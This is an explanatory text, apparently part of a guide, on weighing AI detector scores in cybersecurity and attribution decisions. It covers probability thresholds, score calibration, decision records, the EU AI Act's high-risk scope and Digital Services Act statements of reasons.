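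A probability word may be too vague to show which side of the threshold a judgement falls on. On the US scale, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, which could support either decision about the server. "Very likely" means 80–95%, which could likewise support either decision about the accusation. The note's writer should give the probability as a number when it is near the threshold.

There is often a middle option, and here the company could publish the technical traces of the attack without naming anyone. Suppose the loss from doing this is 20 if Group X is innocent, because the report still casts some suspicion on it, and 40 if Group X is guilty, because the group escapes blame. At 70%, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 40, or 34, which is lower than for either accusing or staying silent. This option also raises the threshold for naming Group X from 90% to about 96%, because the alternative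 to naming is now better than silence. For the same reason, a platform that can label a post needs stronger evidence to remove it than it would if it could only remove the post or leave it up.

Low confidence matters here because waiting for more evidence may be worthwhile. Suppose a week's work on a seized server would either raise the probability to 99% or lower it to 12%. The two results must average to the current 70%, so the higher one has a two-thirds chance. At 99% the company would accuse Group X, with an expected loss of 9, and at 12% it would stay silent, with an expected loss of 12. The weighted average loss is 10, compared with 34 for publishing the traces now, so the week's work is worthwhile if it costs less than 24. If no available evidence could change the probability, waiting would gain nothing.

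### Why a model's score must be calibrated

The threshold applies to probabilities, but a model's score often isn't a probability. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often alerts are real, so about 70% of the alerts it scores at 0.70 are real. A model can rank alerts perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

Training data are a common cause. Developers often give a detector about as many attacks as harmless events, because it learns little from data in which attacks are extremely rare. If s is the score, π₀ the share of attacks in the training data and π the share in the real queue, the corrected probability p follows from

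$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

If a detector trained on data that was half attacks gives a login a score of 0.90, and one event in 1,000 on the network is an attack, the odds that the login is an attack are 9 × 1/999. That is a probability of about 0.9%, well below the 10% needed to isolate the server. A security chief who read the score as a 90% probability would repeatedly take servers offline unnecessarily. This calculation assumes that the scores were calibrated for the training data and that attacks and harmless events look the same in the training data and on the network.

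A SOC with enough resolved alerts can measure calibration directly. If 30 of the last 200 alerts with scores near 0.90 were real, a new one has about a 15% chance of being real. With only 200 alerts, the true figure could plausibly be from 11% to 21%, so it is probably just above the threshold. The SOC should repeat the check regularly. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of the models studied got worse over time. The check also depends on analysts recording outcomes correctly. If they have closed real attacks as benign, the calibrated probability will be too low.

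Attribution scores are much harder to calibrate, because investigators rarely learn for certain who was responsible for an attack. Without a few hundred confirmed cases, nobody can tell whether a score of 0.70 for Group X means a 70% chance that the group was responsible. The analyst can still use the score to decide which group to investigate first, but the probability in her note has to be her own judgement.

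### A usable decision record

The UK standards tell analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, including contradictory evidence, and to record which rival hypotheses they considered. For a decision that relies on AI, the record also needs to show what the model produced and what the person did with it. In the example below, the suspicious login came from a backup job that was still using an administrator's old account name:

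| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Login records from 02:00 to 03:00, with a stored copy |
| Model version and output | Detector 4.2, score 0.90, calibrated probability 15% |
| Explanation shown | Screenshot: repeated failures 0.40, unknown user 0.30, rare address 0.15 |
| Evidence opened | Login log and staff directory |
| Decision | Left the server online, although 15% is above the 10% threshold |
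| Reason for override | The administrator confirmed by phone that the backup job uses the old name |

The record should contain the explanation exactly as it appeared on the screen. Running the explainer again later may give a different result, because some methods use random samples and the vendor may have updated the model. Software can automatically log the inputs, the version and the evidence files the analyst opened, so she has to write only one sentence. The log also shows which files she never opened and so can't have read.

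If a SOC requires a reason only when analysts override the model, they can save effort by agreeing with it. The SOC should therefore also require reasons for a random sample of the verdicts analysts accept. It should keep the model's original output too, since analysts may delete statements of uncertainty from the ticket, as some did at the university. Once the outcomes are known, the SOC can add them to these records and use the data for the next calibration check.

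### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires their makers to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article prescribes an explanation method such as SHAP.

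These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Many of the tools analysts use will probably never be classed as high-risk under the Act. Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. An ordinary alert-triage tool therefore falls outside that category, even at a power company. Police tools are more likely to be covered, because Annex III includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence or profile people in criminal investigations.

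For disinformation detection, the closest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis from the European Partnership for Democracy, explains the two conditions in the European Commission's draft guidelines. The maker must intend the system to influence voters, and people must be directly exposed to its output. A tool that ranks claims about the ballot video for a fact-checker meets neither. The draft also excludes general recommender systems, even though these can affect political opinions.

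The answer is less clear for a system that automatically demotes election posts or shows voters a correction. Its maker would say the purpose is accuracy, but correcting a false rumour about closed polling stations is partly meant to protect turnout. EPD proposes that the guidelines cover recommender systems that developers have tuned to promote or suppress election content, but this is not the Commission's position.

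Having a person approve each output doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify systems by their intended purpose. Systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but not if they profile people. The Commission would assess linked components as a single system, so it would treat a police tool that collects posts, links accounts and profiles their owners as one system. EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that they won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

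Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. Because of the word "exclusively", if an intelligence service and a police force use the same account-linking tool, the exclusion covers the service's national-security work but not an ordinary criminal investigation by the police.

### Reasons for the person affected

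An analyst needs an explanation that helps her catch the model's mistakes. A person whose post has disappeared needs to know what the platform did, on what grounds, and how to challenge it.

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives users a right to a statement of reasons. It applies when a hosting service removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms. The statement must identify the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. It must be specific enough for the user to use those appeals. Exceptions include deceptive high-volume commercial content.

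An adequate statement to the person who posted the ballot video might begin: "We reduced the reach of your post because it presents footage from another country as local election fraud, which our rule on election misinformation prohibits. Software flagged the post and a member of staff made the decision." She can then reply that the footage is local. A list of words that raised the classifier's score would give her nothing to contest. However, an analyst reviewing the classifier would learn little from the statement about why the classifier flagged the post.

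Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system from Annex III to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for the main elements of the decision and the AI's role in it. The right doesn't cover the critical-infrastructure systems in Annex III, and other laws can restrict it. It is less clear when people can rely on this right, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

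### Secrecy

Secrecy limits both kinds of explanation. If a platform told posters exactly which signals its detector uses, it would help operators of fake accounts avoid them. The platform can usually state the facts and the rule without revealing the signals. An intelligence service may be unable to state even the facts, because doing so would expose an informant or a tapped cable.

An explanation that links to a source doesn't help an analyst who lacks permission to open it. Her note should state which evidence she couldn't examine, and someone with access should check that evidence before anyone makes a high-stakes decision.

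Independent oversight partly replaces the explanation that the public can't have. Van Gerwen and colleagues describe a Dutch committee that reviews whether the intelligence services act lawfully, and that found in 2022 that they had not done enough to meet their duty of care when intercepting cable traffic. Such a committee can examine secret evidence, but usually only after the decision, which is too late to stop a false accusation.

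If the energy company can't publish its evidence against Group X, fewer people will believe even a correct accusation, so the company loses less by staying silent. If that loss falls from 100 to 50, the threshold for accusing the group instead of staying silent rises from 90% to about 95%.
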